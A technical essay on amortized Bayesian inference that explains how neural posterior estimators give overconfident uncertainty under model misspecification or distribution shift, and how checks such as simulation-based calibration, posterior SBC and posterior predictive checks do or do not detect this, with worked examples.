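# Misspecification checks from amortized Bayesian inference as a way to detect overconfidence under distribution shift

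## Amortized posterior estimation and two ways its uncertainty fails

Amortized Bayesian inference is a family of statistical methods in which a neural network, trained on simulated data, estimates a model's unknown parameters from any new dataset in a single pass. The network outputs a probability distribution over the parameters, which shows how uncertain each estimate is. Researchers in astrophysics, neuroscience, hydrology and cognitive psychology use these networks, mostly for models too complicated for the standard calculations. The methods are called amortized because training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all later datasets, each of which takes almost no time. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) cites one analysis of more than a million datasets that would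 have taken years with a conventional method.

The reported uncertainty is reliable only when real data resemble the simulations. When they do not, the network still returns a distribution, which may look ordinary. Users of these methods have therefore developed checks on the parameters (simulation-based calibration), on the data (posterior predictive checks) and on the network's compressed summary of the data (tests for data unlike the simulations). Classifiers and language models also produce confidence estimates for inputs unlike their training data, so these checks may be useful outside the sciences that produced them.

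### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis needs two ingredients. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over the unknown parameter θ before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(x | θ), gives the probability of data x for each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Statisticians call it the prior predictive distribution because it describes the datasets the model predicts before any data are observed. Averaging over the posterior instead gives the posterior predictive distribution, which describes the data to expect next.

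The running example is an unknown quantity θ with the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument measures θ 100 times, and each reading follows N(θ, 1). The exact posterior is normal with mean (100/101)x̄, where x̄ is the average reading, and variance 1/101, so its standard deviation is 0.0995. The central 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.164, to either side of the mean. Schmitt and colleagues use the two-dimensional version of this model, also with 100 observations, in their first experiment.

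Coverage is how often intervals stated at a given probability contain the true value, and overconfidence means coverage below the stated level. If someone repeatedly draws θ from the prior, simulates data from the likelihood and computes the exact 90% posterior interval, the intervals will contain θ in 90% of many repetitions. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, gives the same result for every probability level and every quantity computed from θ. The result holds only if the data come from the assumed model. The 90% is also an average over the prior, so coverage for a particular θ can be higher or lower.

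### Training on simulated pairs

Many scientific models exist only as simulators, programs that generate data from given parameter values. Such a simulator defines a likelihood, but nobody can write it down, because computing it would mean adding up the probabilities of every path the program's random steps could take to produce the data.

Neural posterior estimation, or NPE, needs only the ability to run the program. One draws a value of θ from the prior, runs the simulator with it, stores the pair (θ, x), and repeats this thousands of times. One then fits a neural network q(θ | x) to the pairs. The network usually has two parts: a summary network, which compresses the dataset into a short vector, and an inference network, which turns the vector into a distribution over θ. Training minimises the expected negative log posterior density over the simulated pairs:

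L(q) = E[ −log q(θ | x) ], with θ drawn from p(θ) and x from p(x | θ)

The loss is high whenever the network puts little density on the parameter that actually generated the data. To see what the minimum is, one can rewrite it:

L(q) = E[ KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) ) ] + constant, with x drawn from p(x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The constant does not depend on the network, so the exact posterior attains the lowest possible loss, even though training does not require computing it. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best only for the true distribution.

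The guarantee is limited because the outer average runs over p(x), so an error at dataset x counts in proportion to how often the simulator produces data like x. Where the simulator produces nothing, the network can return any distribution without affecting the loss. Schmitt and colleagues trace this to NPE's use of p(x) in place of p*(x), the distribution of real data. Averaging over p*(x) would be preferable, but real data are scarce and their exact posteriors are unknown. The substitution is harmless only in what they call a closed world, where simulations and reality follow the same distribution. The method in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) has the same restriction in a medical-style setting of pooled datasets, where the approximation is valid only over the support of the training simulator, meaning the datasets that it can generate.

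A held-out test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help much either, because here it consists of more simulations rather than real data, as it normally would. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low validation loss therefore confirms good performance only on simulated data.

### Case A: the exact posterior of a wrong model

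Even if the computation is perfect, the uncertainty can be wrong because of misspecification, which is a mismatch between the assumed model (the prior and simulator together) and the process that produced the real data.

In case A the instrument is noisier than the analyst believes. The real noise variance is 4, while the model says 1. The posterior variance stays at 1/101, since in this model it depends only on the number of readings, and the 90% interval still extends 0.164 to either side. The average reading x̄, however, now scatters around θ with variance 4/100. With θ drawn from the prior, the error of the posterior mean has variance

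(100/101)² × 0.04 + (1/101)² ≈ 0.0393

and so a standard deviation of 0.198. The interval contains θ when the error is smaller than 0.164, which is 0.826 standard deviations. A normal variable falls within that range 59% of the time. The analyst reports 90% and gets 59%.

More data would not help, because the interval and the real scatter shrink at the same rate and coverage settles at 59%.

This is an instance of a general result that Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. Under stated conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates near the parameter values whose distributions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. In case A the closest value is the true mean, so the posterior concentrates near it, but with the wrong width. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, a later paper by Kleijn and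 van der Vaart, concludes that Bayesian intervals are not valid confidence intervals when the model is wrong.

The reason is that two quantities, D and V, are equal only when the model is right. In the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) defines D as the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the closest parameter and V as the variance of the log-likelihood's slope there. For large samples, the posterior variance approaches D⁻¹, but the estimate's actual variance approaches D⁻¹VD⁻¹, known as the sandwich covariance. In case A, D is 100 and V is 400, so the stated variance is 0.01 and the actual variance is 0.04.

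*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that intervals from a misspecified posterior may be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. If the real noise variance in the example were 0.25 instead of 4, the 90% intervals would cover about 99.9%. The model would be just as wrong, but it would not cause overconfidence.

All of this applies equally to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard non-amortized method, which runs a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. A sampler that converges will, as Kühmichel and colleagues put it, return the assumed model's posterior by construction, however poorly that posterior represents reality. MCMC would give 59% coverage in case A too. But its output at least has a definite meaning, since with more data it closes in on the KL-closest parameter. (Whether anyone wants that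 parameter is another matter. The 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues warns that KL divergence is particularly sensitive to outliers and contaminated data.)

### Amortization error: the network departs from the exact posterior

A network has no such guarantee. Amortization error is the gap between the network's posterior and the exact posterior of the assumed model, and it occurs in addition to any error from misspecification.

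In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) use a slightly narrower quantity, which is how far the network's loss at the observed dataset exceeds the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could reach there. They split this excess into estimation error, which arises even on familiar data, and extrapolation error, which arises when the data lie outside what the simulator can produce.

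Olischläger and colleagues attribute estimation error to limited network capacity, too few simulations and training that gets stuck. In one typical failure, the summary network never picks up information about some parameter, so the inference network returns the prior for it, and the posterior is too wide. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found the same direction of error when varying the simulation budget for a model of microscopic inclusions in steel. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulated datasets, the network's 80% intervals covered the true value in 97% of 100 runs. With a million simulated datasets, the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals matched their nominal coverage. More computing power can therefore reduce this part of the error, which need not cause overconfidence even when it is present.

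More simulations do not always reduce extrapolation error. Frazier and colleagues took a time-series model in which the expected sample variance cannot fall below 1, and gave the network observed variances of 0.99 and 0.01. A larger simulation budget brought the network closer to the exact posterior at 0.99, just outside the model's range, but not at 0.01, because the extra simulated datasets were all far from the observed one.

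Coverage can fall to zero. Kelly and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, which describes only positive quantities, to samples of 200 values, about 5% of which came from a contaminating source centred on −1. The network received each sample's mean, variance and minimum. Over 100 repetitions, its 95% intervals never contained the target value, defined as the parameter that best matches the mean and variance. Besides the contamination, the broad prior contributed to the failure by filling the training set with extreme simulations. Concentrating the training on simulations near the observed data raised coverage only to between 17% and 19%. Allowing instead for error in the observed summaries raised it to 30%. Both repairs together raised it to between 85% and 98%, which suggests that estimation and extrapolation error both mattered. No Weibull distribution can produce a negative minimum,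 so the likelihood of these summaries is zero for every parameter value and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The assumed model therefore has no exact posterior for these summaries, although the network returned a confident answer.

Networks do not always become overconfident on data unlike their training data, however. In a second experiment in the same paper, with an unmodelled drift in a six-variable time series, plain NPE's 95% intervals for the noise level contained the true value of 0.1 every time, but only because they were very wide. The estimates were off by 0.40 on average. In the 2025 review, Kelly and colleagues fitted a simple moving-average model to data from a different process with changing volatility. NPE settled near the sensible value, while a network trained to approximate the likelihood concentrated its posterior at the edge of the permitted range. Kelly and colleagues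 consider it hard to predict which method will do well.

Comparing the network's posterior with one from MCMC shows how much error comes from the network, because both methods target the same posterior. Schmitt and colleagues made this comparison for a model of reaction times in psychological experiments. The two posteriors were nearly the same on data that followed the model, but disagreed considerably on data that included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the simulator left out. Here misspecification caused the amortization error by moving the data away from the simulations. Misspecification and amortization error can also occur separately. A network that reproduces the exact formula of the running example has no amortization error in case A, but its intervals still cover only 59%.

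### Case B: the right model and a surprising parameter

In case B the noise variance is 1, as assumed, but θ is 6, six standard deviations from the centre of the prior. The prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero by 6/101, or 0.059. Around that shifted centre the posterior mean scatters with a standard deviation of 100/101 × 0.1, or 0.099. The interval contains θ when the error lies between −0.164 and 0.164. Measured from the shifted centre, those limits are

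(−0.164 + 0.059) / 0.099 ≈ −1.05 and (0.164 + 0.059) / 0.099 ≈ 2.25

standard deviations, and a normal variable falls between them 84% of the time. The exact posterior loses six percentage points of coverage to a prior that was badly off. With 1,000 readings the pull shrinks to 0.006 and coverage recovers to about 89%. There is no conflict with the 90% identity, which averages over the prior, where values like 6 almost never occur.

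The 84% figure applies to the exact posterior, and a network may do much worse. The largest absolute value among a million draws from N(0, 1) is typically about 5, so a network trained on a million simulations would have no example near θ = 6 and would have to extrapolate.

Whether case B counts as misspecified depends on the definition. Under the common, likelihood-based definition, a model is well specified if p(x | θ*) equals the true distribution p*(x) for some parameter value θ*. For simulation-based work, Schmitt and colleagues propose calling a model well specified if the divergence between its prior predictive distribution p(x) and p*(x) is below a chosen threshold. Under their definition, a model can also be misspecified because of its prior.

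| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the model | Noise variance 4, assumed 1 | θ = 6, prior N(0, 1) |
| Likelihood-centred definition | Misspecified | Well specified |
| Prior predictive definition | Misspecified | Misspecified |
| Coverage of exact 90% intervals, 100 readings | 59% | 84% |
| The same with unlimited readings | 59% | 90% |

The argument for the broader definition is that the network is trained on samples from p(x), so a wrong prior deprives it of relevant examples just as a wrong likelihood does. In their experiments on the Gaussian model, shifts in the prior worsened the network's estimates. Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, also count conflict between prior and data as a source of misspecification, along with structural error in the simulator and observations outside the simulated range. Their example is a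 coastal flood model that is calibrated on historical storms and confidently underestimates the surge from a rare Category 5 hurricane.

The broader definition compares populations of datasets, so it can count a population as misspecified merely because it is narrower than p(x). If every real dataset had θ close to 0.3, the prior predictive distribution would be a poor match, yet the exact posterior would still be reliable. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge this case and treat it as inefficient training, which may hurt when simulations are few. Their definition is best read as describing which data the network was trained on, while the likelihood-centred one concerns whether the exact posterior rests on a true model. Neither defines overconfidence, since the instrument with noise variance 0.25 is misspecified under both and its intervals are too wide.

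### Harmful shift

Someone who relies on the output needs to know whether a shift is harmful, meaning that the change in the data makes predictions worse or stated uncertainty wrong. Case A is always harmful. Case B is nearly harmless if the posterior is exact, but may be very harmful if a network has to extrapolate.

Case A is the worse of the two, and it is also harder to detect. In case B, the average reading lies about six standard deviations from its expected value under the prior predictive distribution, so almost any test for unusual data would flag it. In case A, the average looks normal, with a variance across datasets of 1.04 where the model implies 1.01. The spread of readings within a dataset is near 4 where the model allows roughly 1 ± 0.14, so a check must compute that spread to detect the problem.

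The question for deployed predictors is whether a check can catch datasets like A without raising too many alarms over datasets like B. Suppose a predictor that extrapolates well receives a stream of datasets, of which one in a hundred is like A and ten in a hundred are like B. A detector that flags every unusual dataset would raise eleven alarms per hundred datasets, ten of them over intervals that are only slightly too narrow, and its user would have good reason to start ignoring it.

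## Simulation-based calibration: what it tests and what it cannot see

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) looks for amortization error by testing whether a posterior estimator reports the right uncertainty on data from the assumed model. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in its current form as a check on any algorithm that can produce posterior draws. SBC usually requires posteriors for hundreds of simulated datasets, which can take hours with MCMC. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a trained network produces them quickly enough for routine SBC.

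### From a prior draw to a rank

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ* to obtain a dataset x.
3. Draw L values θ₁, …, θ_L from the estimated posterior q(θ | x).
4. Record the rank of θ*, which is the number of draws smaller than θ* and lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat many times and test whether all L + 1 ranks occur equally often.

A model with several parameters gives a separate set of ranks for each.

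To see why an exact posterior gives uniform ranks, one can write the probability of a simulated pair in two ways:

p(θ*) p(x | θ*) = p(x) p(θ* | x)

The left side describes steps 1 and 2. The right side describes drawing a dataset from the prior predictive distribution and then drawing θ* from that dataset's exact posterior. Both procedures produce pairs with the same distribution. So if q is exact, then for any given x, θ* and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and θ* is equally likely to take any place in their order. Since this is true for every x, it is also true on average over all simulated datasets.

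The pattern of departure from uniformity shows how the posterior is wrong. If the network's posterior is too narrow, θ* often falls above or below nearly all the draws, so extreme ranks are too common. If the posterior is too wide, θ* usually falls near the middle of the draws. If the draws tend to be too large, θ* tends to rank low. Analysts plot either a histogram of the ranks or their empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives the share of ranks at or below each value. For uniform ranks the ECDF follows a straight diagonal, and the usual plot shows the difference from that diagonal. The table gives the expected pattern for normal posteriors and a large L.

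| Network's posterior | Share in lowest 5% of ranks | Share in highest 5% | Histogram | ECDF minus diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5% | 5% | Flat | Near zero |
| Half the correct width | 21% | 21% | ∪-shaped | Above zero, then below |
| Twice the correct width | 0.05% | 0.05% | ∩-shaped | Below zero, then above |
| Correct width, centred one standard deviation too high | 26% | 0.4% | Slopes down | Above zero throughout |

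Errors this large show up within a hundred repetitions, but smaller ones are harder to detect. A posterior 5% too narrow puts 11.8% of the ranks in the lowest and highest twentieths of the range combined, instead of 10%, and with 1,000 repetitions chance alone shifts that figure by about one percentage point. Talts and colleagues found a small error when they tested a fast approximate method on a spatial model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. After 1,000 repetitions the histogram looked acceptable, but the ECDF showed a slight excess of low ranks.

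SBC does find overconfident networks. *OneFlowSBI* (2026), a paper on a single network that answers several kinds of inference query, reports a test with 1,000 new simulated pairs and 399 posterior draws for each. Coverage matched the stated level on most benchmark tasks, but fell clearly below it on a task whose data included 92 irrelevant, heavy-tailed noise values.

A failed SBC test does not measure how bad a posterior is. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) trained four neural methods on the same 10,000 simulations of a falling feather, with gravity and air drag as the unknowns. SBC rejected neural posterior estimation (p = 0.000033) but not neural ratio estimation (p = 0.22). The latter trains a classifier to estimate how much each parameter value raises the probability of the data. Yet the rejected network gave the true parameters a higher log density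 on average, 1.55 against 0.90, so it was closer to the exact posterior in KL divergence. The p-value reflected only how easily 1,000 repetitions could expose an error in the one quantity Delaunoy ranked, the product of the two unknowns.

### Wrong posteriors that pass

A wrong posterior can still produce uniform ranks. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the test, because θ* and the L draws are then all independent draws from the prior. In the running example, such a network would give a 90% interval from −1.645 to 1.645 for every dataset. That interval is ten times as wide as the exact one, but it would still contain θ* in 90% of repetitions.

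One response is to check the posterior's width as well. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, recommend choosing the estimator with the narrowest uncertainty regions among those that are well calibrated. This works for comparing estimators, but a wide posterior is not itself a fault, since some data contain little information about a parameter.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) found a more direct repair in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. They used the prior in place of the posterior in a small normal model and split the simulated datasets into two halves by average value. The ranks were far from uniform in each half, but the deviations cancelled when the halves were combined. They proved that a wrong distribution for the ranked quantity can pass only if some subset of datasets has non-uniform ranks and the remaining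 datasets offset them.

Modrák and colleagues address this by using a test quantity f(θ, x) that depends on the data as well as the parameter, and ranking f(θ*, x) among f(θ₁, x), …, f(θ_L, x). An exact posterior still gives uniform ranks, since the proof holds x fixed, but errors from different datasets can now add up instead of cancelling. They also proved that one such quantity, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the network's density, is sensitive to any error, but it can't be used in practice because computing it requires the exact posterior.

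They recommend the log-likelihood, log p(x | θ), as a substitute, and Bayes' rule shows why it works so well against a network that returns the prior. The ideal ratio is then

p(θ | x) / p(θ) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

and since p(x) is the same for every θ, ranking by the likelihood is equivalent to ranking by the ideal ratio. In the running example, the log-likelihood falls with the squared distance between θ and the average reading x̄. The true θ* is typically within 0.1 of x̄, while draws from the prior are scattered ten times as widely. So θ* outranks more than 95% of them on average, and a few repetitions are enough to expose the network.

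Simulations by Modrák and colleagues support this, with limits. Checking the log-likelihood detected a posterior equal to the prior after a handful of repetitions, and one computed without the first of three observations after about 20. When the posterior omitted one observation in 20, however, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 repetitions, although checking the likelihood of the omitted observation alone detected the problem fairly quickly. In a test of a programming error in a model of ordered proportions, checking some individual parameters detected the error much sooner than checking the log-likelihood.

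The main obstacle for amortized inference is that many simulators have no explicit likelihood to compute, so their users need another data-dependent quantity. In the running example, θ multiplied by the sign of x̄ would work. This product is nearly always positive for the true parameter but only half the time for draws from the prior, so almost all the ranks would fall in the upper half. Finding an equally good quantity for a complicated simulator requires some idea of how the network might fail.

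Exact cancellation is otherwise rare. Modrák and colleagues had to construct a posterior carefully to make opposite errors cancel for each parameter, and they could not find a plausible programming mistake with the same effect. Ranking the parameter's absolute value exposed the errors. A more realistic danger is dilution, where too few repetitions fall in the region where the network fails. If that region has 1% of the prior probability, only about ten of 1,000 repetitions land there. In case B, where θ is 6, about one prior draw in a billion is that large, so ordinary SBC would almost never test the network there.

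### Coverage tests, random reference points and a local classifier

Expected coverage tests use the same simulated pairs but count how often a stated region contains θ*. The region is usually the smallest set of parameter values that holds, say, 90% of the network's posterior. *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), describes the test as a special case of SBC in which the ranked quantity is the network's own density, q(θ | x).

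Because that density involves all the parameters together, the test can detect wrong correlations, which SBC on single parameters misses. Modrák and colleagues gave an example in which the exact posterior had a correlation of 0.8 between two parameters and the approximation had none, yet each parameter passed SBC on its own. However, expected coverage does not show which parameter's posterior is wrong. It also cannot distinguish a posterior that is too narrow from one in the wrong place, since both reduce coverage. A network that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes this test, because the ranked quantity no longer depends on the data when q(θ | x) equals p(θ).

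Delaunoy argues that scientists should measure coverage because an interval that is too narrow can exclude a true theory, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude a false one. The same thesis includes a large comparison in which every method tested could produce regions that were too small. The comparison assumed a correct simulator, so all the overconfidence came from approximation.

TARP, short for tests of accuracy with random points, ranks parameter values by their distance to a reference point. It needs only posterior draws, so it also suits networks whose density is slow or impossible to compute. Delaunoy reports a stronger guarantee than for ordinary SBC: uniform ranks imply an exact posterior in the limit of many simulations. The guarantee requires reference points that depend on the data. If they don't, a network that returns the prior still passes, for the same reason as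 before. In the running example, ranking by distance to x̄ reverses the log-likelihood ranking, so the test detects such a network without computing a likelihood.

SBC, expected coverage and TARP average over simulated datasets, whereas the local classifier two-sample test (L-C2ST) gives a result for one dataset. It trains a classifier to distinguish a set of simulated pairs (θ, x) from a second set in which each θ is replaced with a draw from q(θ | x). If q is exact, the two sets have the same distribution and the best classifier assigns probability ½ everywhere. A departure from ½ at the dataset of interest is evidence of an error in q there. Training more classifiers on the merged sets with randomly assigned labels shows how large a departure chance could produce.

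Deistler and colleagues consider local checks better at finding subtle failures, but warn that they require more computation and that the additional network may itself be badly trained. Misspecification adds another difficulty, because the classifier has learned only from simulations and must extrapolate, just as the posterior network does, when a real dataset is unlike any of them.

### Posterior SBC

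Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, bring the real data into the check. Their starting point is that the posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next. Given the real data x_obs, they draw a parameter θ′ from the estimated posterior q(θ | x_obs) and simulate a new dataset y with it. They then compute a second posterior from x_obs and y together, and rank θ′ among its draws. If inference is exact the ranks are uniform, because

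p(θ′ | x_obs) p(y | θ′) = p(y | x_obs) p(θ′ | x_obs, y)

This is the earlier identity with every term conditioned on x_obs. An amortized network can compute the second posterior without retraining, as long as its training included datasets of the combined size.

Their first case study shows that averaging over the prior can hide problems that appear on particular datasets. They used an MCMC sampler to fit two mathematically equivalent versions of a model with 50 groups of five observations each. The "centred" version sampled the group means directly, and the "non-centred" version sampled their standardised deviations from the overall mean. After 500 iterations of ordinary SBC, neither version showed a noticeable problem. They then ran 500 iterations of posterior SBC on a dataset whose groups differed widely while observations within each group were close together. The non-centred version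 gave too little probability to high values of the overall mean and of the spread between groups. On a dataset with the opposite pattern, the centred version overestimated the spread between groups.

The exact posterior is the same for both versions, so these faults were purely computational. The sampler had also issued warnings, though they did not show the direction or size of the error. Amortized networks give no comparable warnings.

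The second case study, on historical numbers of hare and lynx pelts, had the opposite result. Ordinary SBC showed signs of miscalibration in the log-likelihood after 250 iterations, because the broad priors often produced populations that the sampler handled badly. Posterior SBC found no problem near the real data in 500 iterations, and took 2.5 hours, compared with 6.5 for ordinary SBC.

Case B is a setting where this focus should help. An exact posterior would pass, and a network that extrapolated badly near θ = 6 would probably fail. The alarm would therefore depend on whether the network makes an error, and not merely on whether the dataset is unusual. (The exact posterior's modest loss of coverage in case B, from 90% to 84%, would go unnoticed.)

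Posterior SBC is less sensitive to overconfidence than ordinary SBC because it draws θ′ from the approximate posterior it is testing. Suppose a network in the running example always reports half the correct standard deviation. In ordinary SBC, its 90% intervals contain θ* 59% of the time. In posterior SBC, they contain θ′ 70% of the time, because the values of θ′ are also too close together. If the network's posterior is too narrow only at x_obs and exact on the combined data, the intervals contain θ′ 96% of the time, and the histogram suggests underconfidence. The plots therefore show the direction of an error reliably only if the posterior on the combined data has the same fault as the posterior at x_obs.

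*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) addresses this weakness by widening the posterior, for instance by making its standard deviations 25% larger, and using the result as the prior for SBC. This tests nearby parameter values to which an overconfident posterior gives too little weight. But widening can also dilute a fault near the centre, so Picchini treats a failure without widening as evidence of a problem even if the wider check passes.

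### Why a wrong model passes

In case A the real noise variance is 4 but the model assumes 1, so the model's exact posterior gives 90% intervals that contain the true value only 59% of the time. Ordinary SBC draws its parameters from the assumed prior and its readings from N(θ, 1). It uses no data from the real instrument, so a network that reproduces that posterior exactly passes. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that calibration tests in general are restricted to simulated observations, and Modrák and colleagues write that SBC cannot reveal a discrepancy between the model and the process behind the real data.

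The intervals from the network that reports half the correct standard deviation also cover the true value 59% of the time, but SBC easily detects this error because it occurs on simulated data.

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses SBC's simulations to correct the intervals as well as check them. In case A the ranks are already uniform, so there would be nothing to correct and coverage would stay at 59%.

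The model also passes posterior SBC, even though this check uses the 100 real readings. The first posterior has mean (100/101)x̄ and variance 1/101. The check draws θ′ from it and simulates 100 new readings from N(θ′, 1), with average ȳ. The second posterior has mean (100x̄ + 100ȳ)/201 and variance 1/201. Under the procedure that generated θ′ and the new readings, this is exactly the distribution of θ′ given both sets of readings, so the ranks are uniform. The real data enter only through x̄, and any other value of x̄ would have given the same result.

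The argument extends beyond this example. Let α be the check's false-alarm rate, say 5%. With exact inference, the ranks are uniform for every possible x_obs, so the check raises an alarm with probability α on any real dataset. The average over real datasets is also α, whatever distribution they come from, so posterior SBC with exact inference is no more likely to raise an alarm when the model is wrong than when it is right. The same holds for Picchini's version, since its new data also come from the assumed simulator. The only exception is data that the model cannot produce, such as the negative values in the Weibull experiment, for which no exact posterior exists.

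Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that biased inference would remain consistent after conditioning on more data. That is reasonable for a faulty sampler or network, because there is no reason to expect its errors to follow Bayes' rule. But the exact posterior of a wrong model does follow Bayes' rule, so its consistency is no reason to trust it more.

A wrong model can still cause a failure indirectly, by producing data on which the network makes errors. In case A, whether this happens depends on what the summary network has learned. If it passes on only the average, which contains all the information about θ in the assumed model, the excess spread doesn't affect the posterior and the check passes. If it also passes on some information about the spread, the inference network receives a value about 21 standard deviations from those in its training data, and its output may become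 inconsistent. The check is therefore less likely to detect the wrong model when the network is better.

This affects how to read the third case study by Säilynoja and colleagues, the one with an amortized estimator. They trained networks for two drift-diffusion models, which treat a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a threshold and here also link it to brain measurements. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both models, at the size of the real datasets and at twice that size. But posterior SBC on two real datasets showed minor problems with the first model on one dataset and none on the other. The second model was severely miscalibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time a person needs to encode what they see.

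Säilynoja and colleagues suggest refining the second model, with particular attention to that parameter. The result shows that the model's reported uncertainty needs investigation before anyone relies on it. However, an exact posterior would have passed, so the failure shows an error in the network and not necessarily in the model. Misspecification may have moved the real data away from the simulations, which might require a new simulator, or the network may have learned that part of the parameter space poorly, which more training could fix. The check cannot distinguish these explanations.

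SBC can measure the harm from a particular misspecification if the analyst builds it into the simulations. Talts and colleagues drew regression slopes from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted them with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. The ranks formed a clear ∪ shape, the sign of overconfidence. In case A, an analyst who suspects a noisy instrument can likewise simulate readings with a noise variance of 4, leave the estimator unchanged and find that 41% of the true values fall outside the 90% intervals. This shows how much that much noise would matter, but checking whether the real instrument is that noisy requires comparing the spread of the real readings with what the model predicts.

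## Posterior predictive checks: comparing real data with the fitted model's data

Posterior predictive checks make this kind of comparison. The analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks at where the real dataset falls among them. Given real data x and an estimated posterior q(θ | x), the procedure is:

1. Choose a discrepancy function D, which turns a dataset, and sometimes the parameters as well, into a single number.
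2. Draw θ from q(θ | x).
3. Run the simulator with θ to obtain a replicate x_rep, a dataset of the same size as x.
4. Compare D(x_rep, θ) with D(x, θ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and record how often the replicate's value is at least as large as the real one.

That proportion estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P( D(x_rep, θ) ≥ D(x, θ) | x )

A p-value near 0 means the real data have a larger discrepancy than the fitted model typically produces, and a p-value near 1 means they have a smaller one. The check needs only posterior draws and a simulator, so it works without an explicit likelihood.

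Gelman, Meng and Stern's *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (1996) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Guttman and its formal definition to Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). In Rubin's version, D depends only on the data, and the result is the classical p-value for each θ, averaged over the posterior. Gelman and colleagues also allowed D to depend on θ.

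Their motivating example shows why. A model of a brain scan had to fit an image to 22,464 detector counts. The best-fitting image left a χ² discrepancy (the sum of squared errors, each divided by its expected variance) of about 30,000. Random noise could explain at most about 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. But if an improved model had reduced the discrepancy to 22,000 or 20,000, nobody could have told whether that model was adequate, because a flexible image fits an unknown amount of the noise. Computing the discrepancy at posterior draws of θ, for both the real and replicated data, avoids this problem because it measures the distance from the data to the model at each θ rather than to a best fit.

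### Case A with two discrepancy functions

In case A the instrument's noise variance is 4 and the model assumes 1. Suppose first that D is the sample mean. Averaging 100 new readings adds a variance of 1/100 to the posterior's 1/101, so the replicate means follow

N( (100/101)x̄, 1/101 + 1/100 )

with a standard deviation of 0.141. The real mean lies only x̄/101 from the centre of this distribution. Even if x̄ is 2, the distance is 0.02, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the p-value is 0.44. The check passes because fitting the model has already moved the replicates to the real mean.

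Now let D be the sample variance. The replicates' variances centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14 for any value of θ. The real readings have a variance near 4, about 21 standard deviations higher, and the p-value is practically zero.

Both checks use the same data and posterior, so any difference in their results comes from the discrepancy function. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the user guide for the modelling program Stan, lists means, standard deviations and quantiles as typical features to compare. In case A, comparing means would miss the problem, while comparing standard deviations would reveal it.

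The sample variance works here because the posterior's width depends on the assumed noise. Comparing the sample variance with 1 tests whether the curvature equals the slope variance, an equality that coverage depends on.

Checks on other discrepancies can fail because of differences that hardly affect coverage. If the noise followed an exponential distribution shifted to mean 0, with variance 1, the average of 100 readings would still be close to normal and the 90% intervals would still cover about 90%. But the sample skewness would usually exceed 1, compared with roughly 0 ± 0.24 under the model, so a check on skewness would fail. The direction of a failure also matters. For the quiet instrument with noise variance 0.25, the variance check gives a p-value near 1, and the intervals are too wide.

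A predictive check also reveals little about errors in the posterior's width. If a network reports half the correct posterior standard deviation, the spread of the replicate means falls only from 0.141 to 0.112, and the p-value for the mean stays near 0.5. The variance check passes too, because the simulator is correct. Simulation-based calibration easily exposes such a network, so each kind of check detects the fault that the other misses.

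### Using the data twice

Nearly every dataset would pass the mean check, whether the model was right or wrong. For a calibrated test, p-values from a correct model are uniform between 0 and 1, so 5% fall below 0.05. Here 95% of them fall between about 0.44 and 0.56. To get a p-value below 0.05, x̄ would have to exceed 23, even though the prior's standard deviation is 1.

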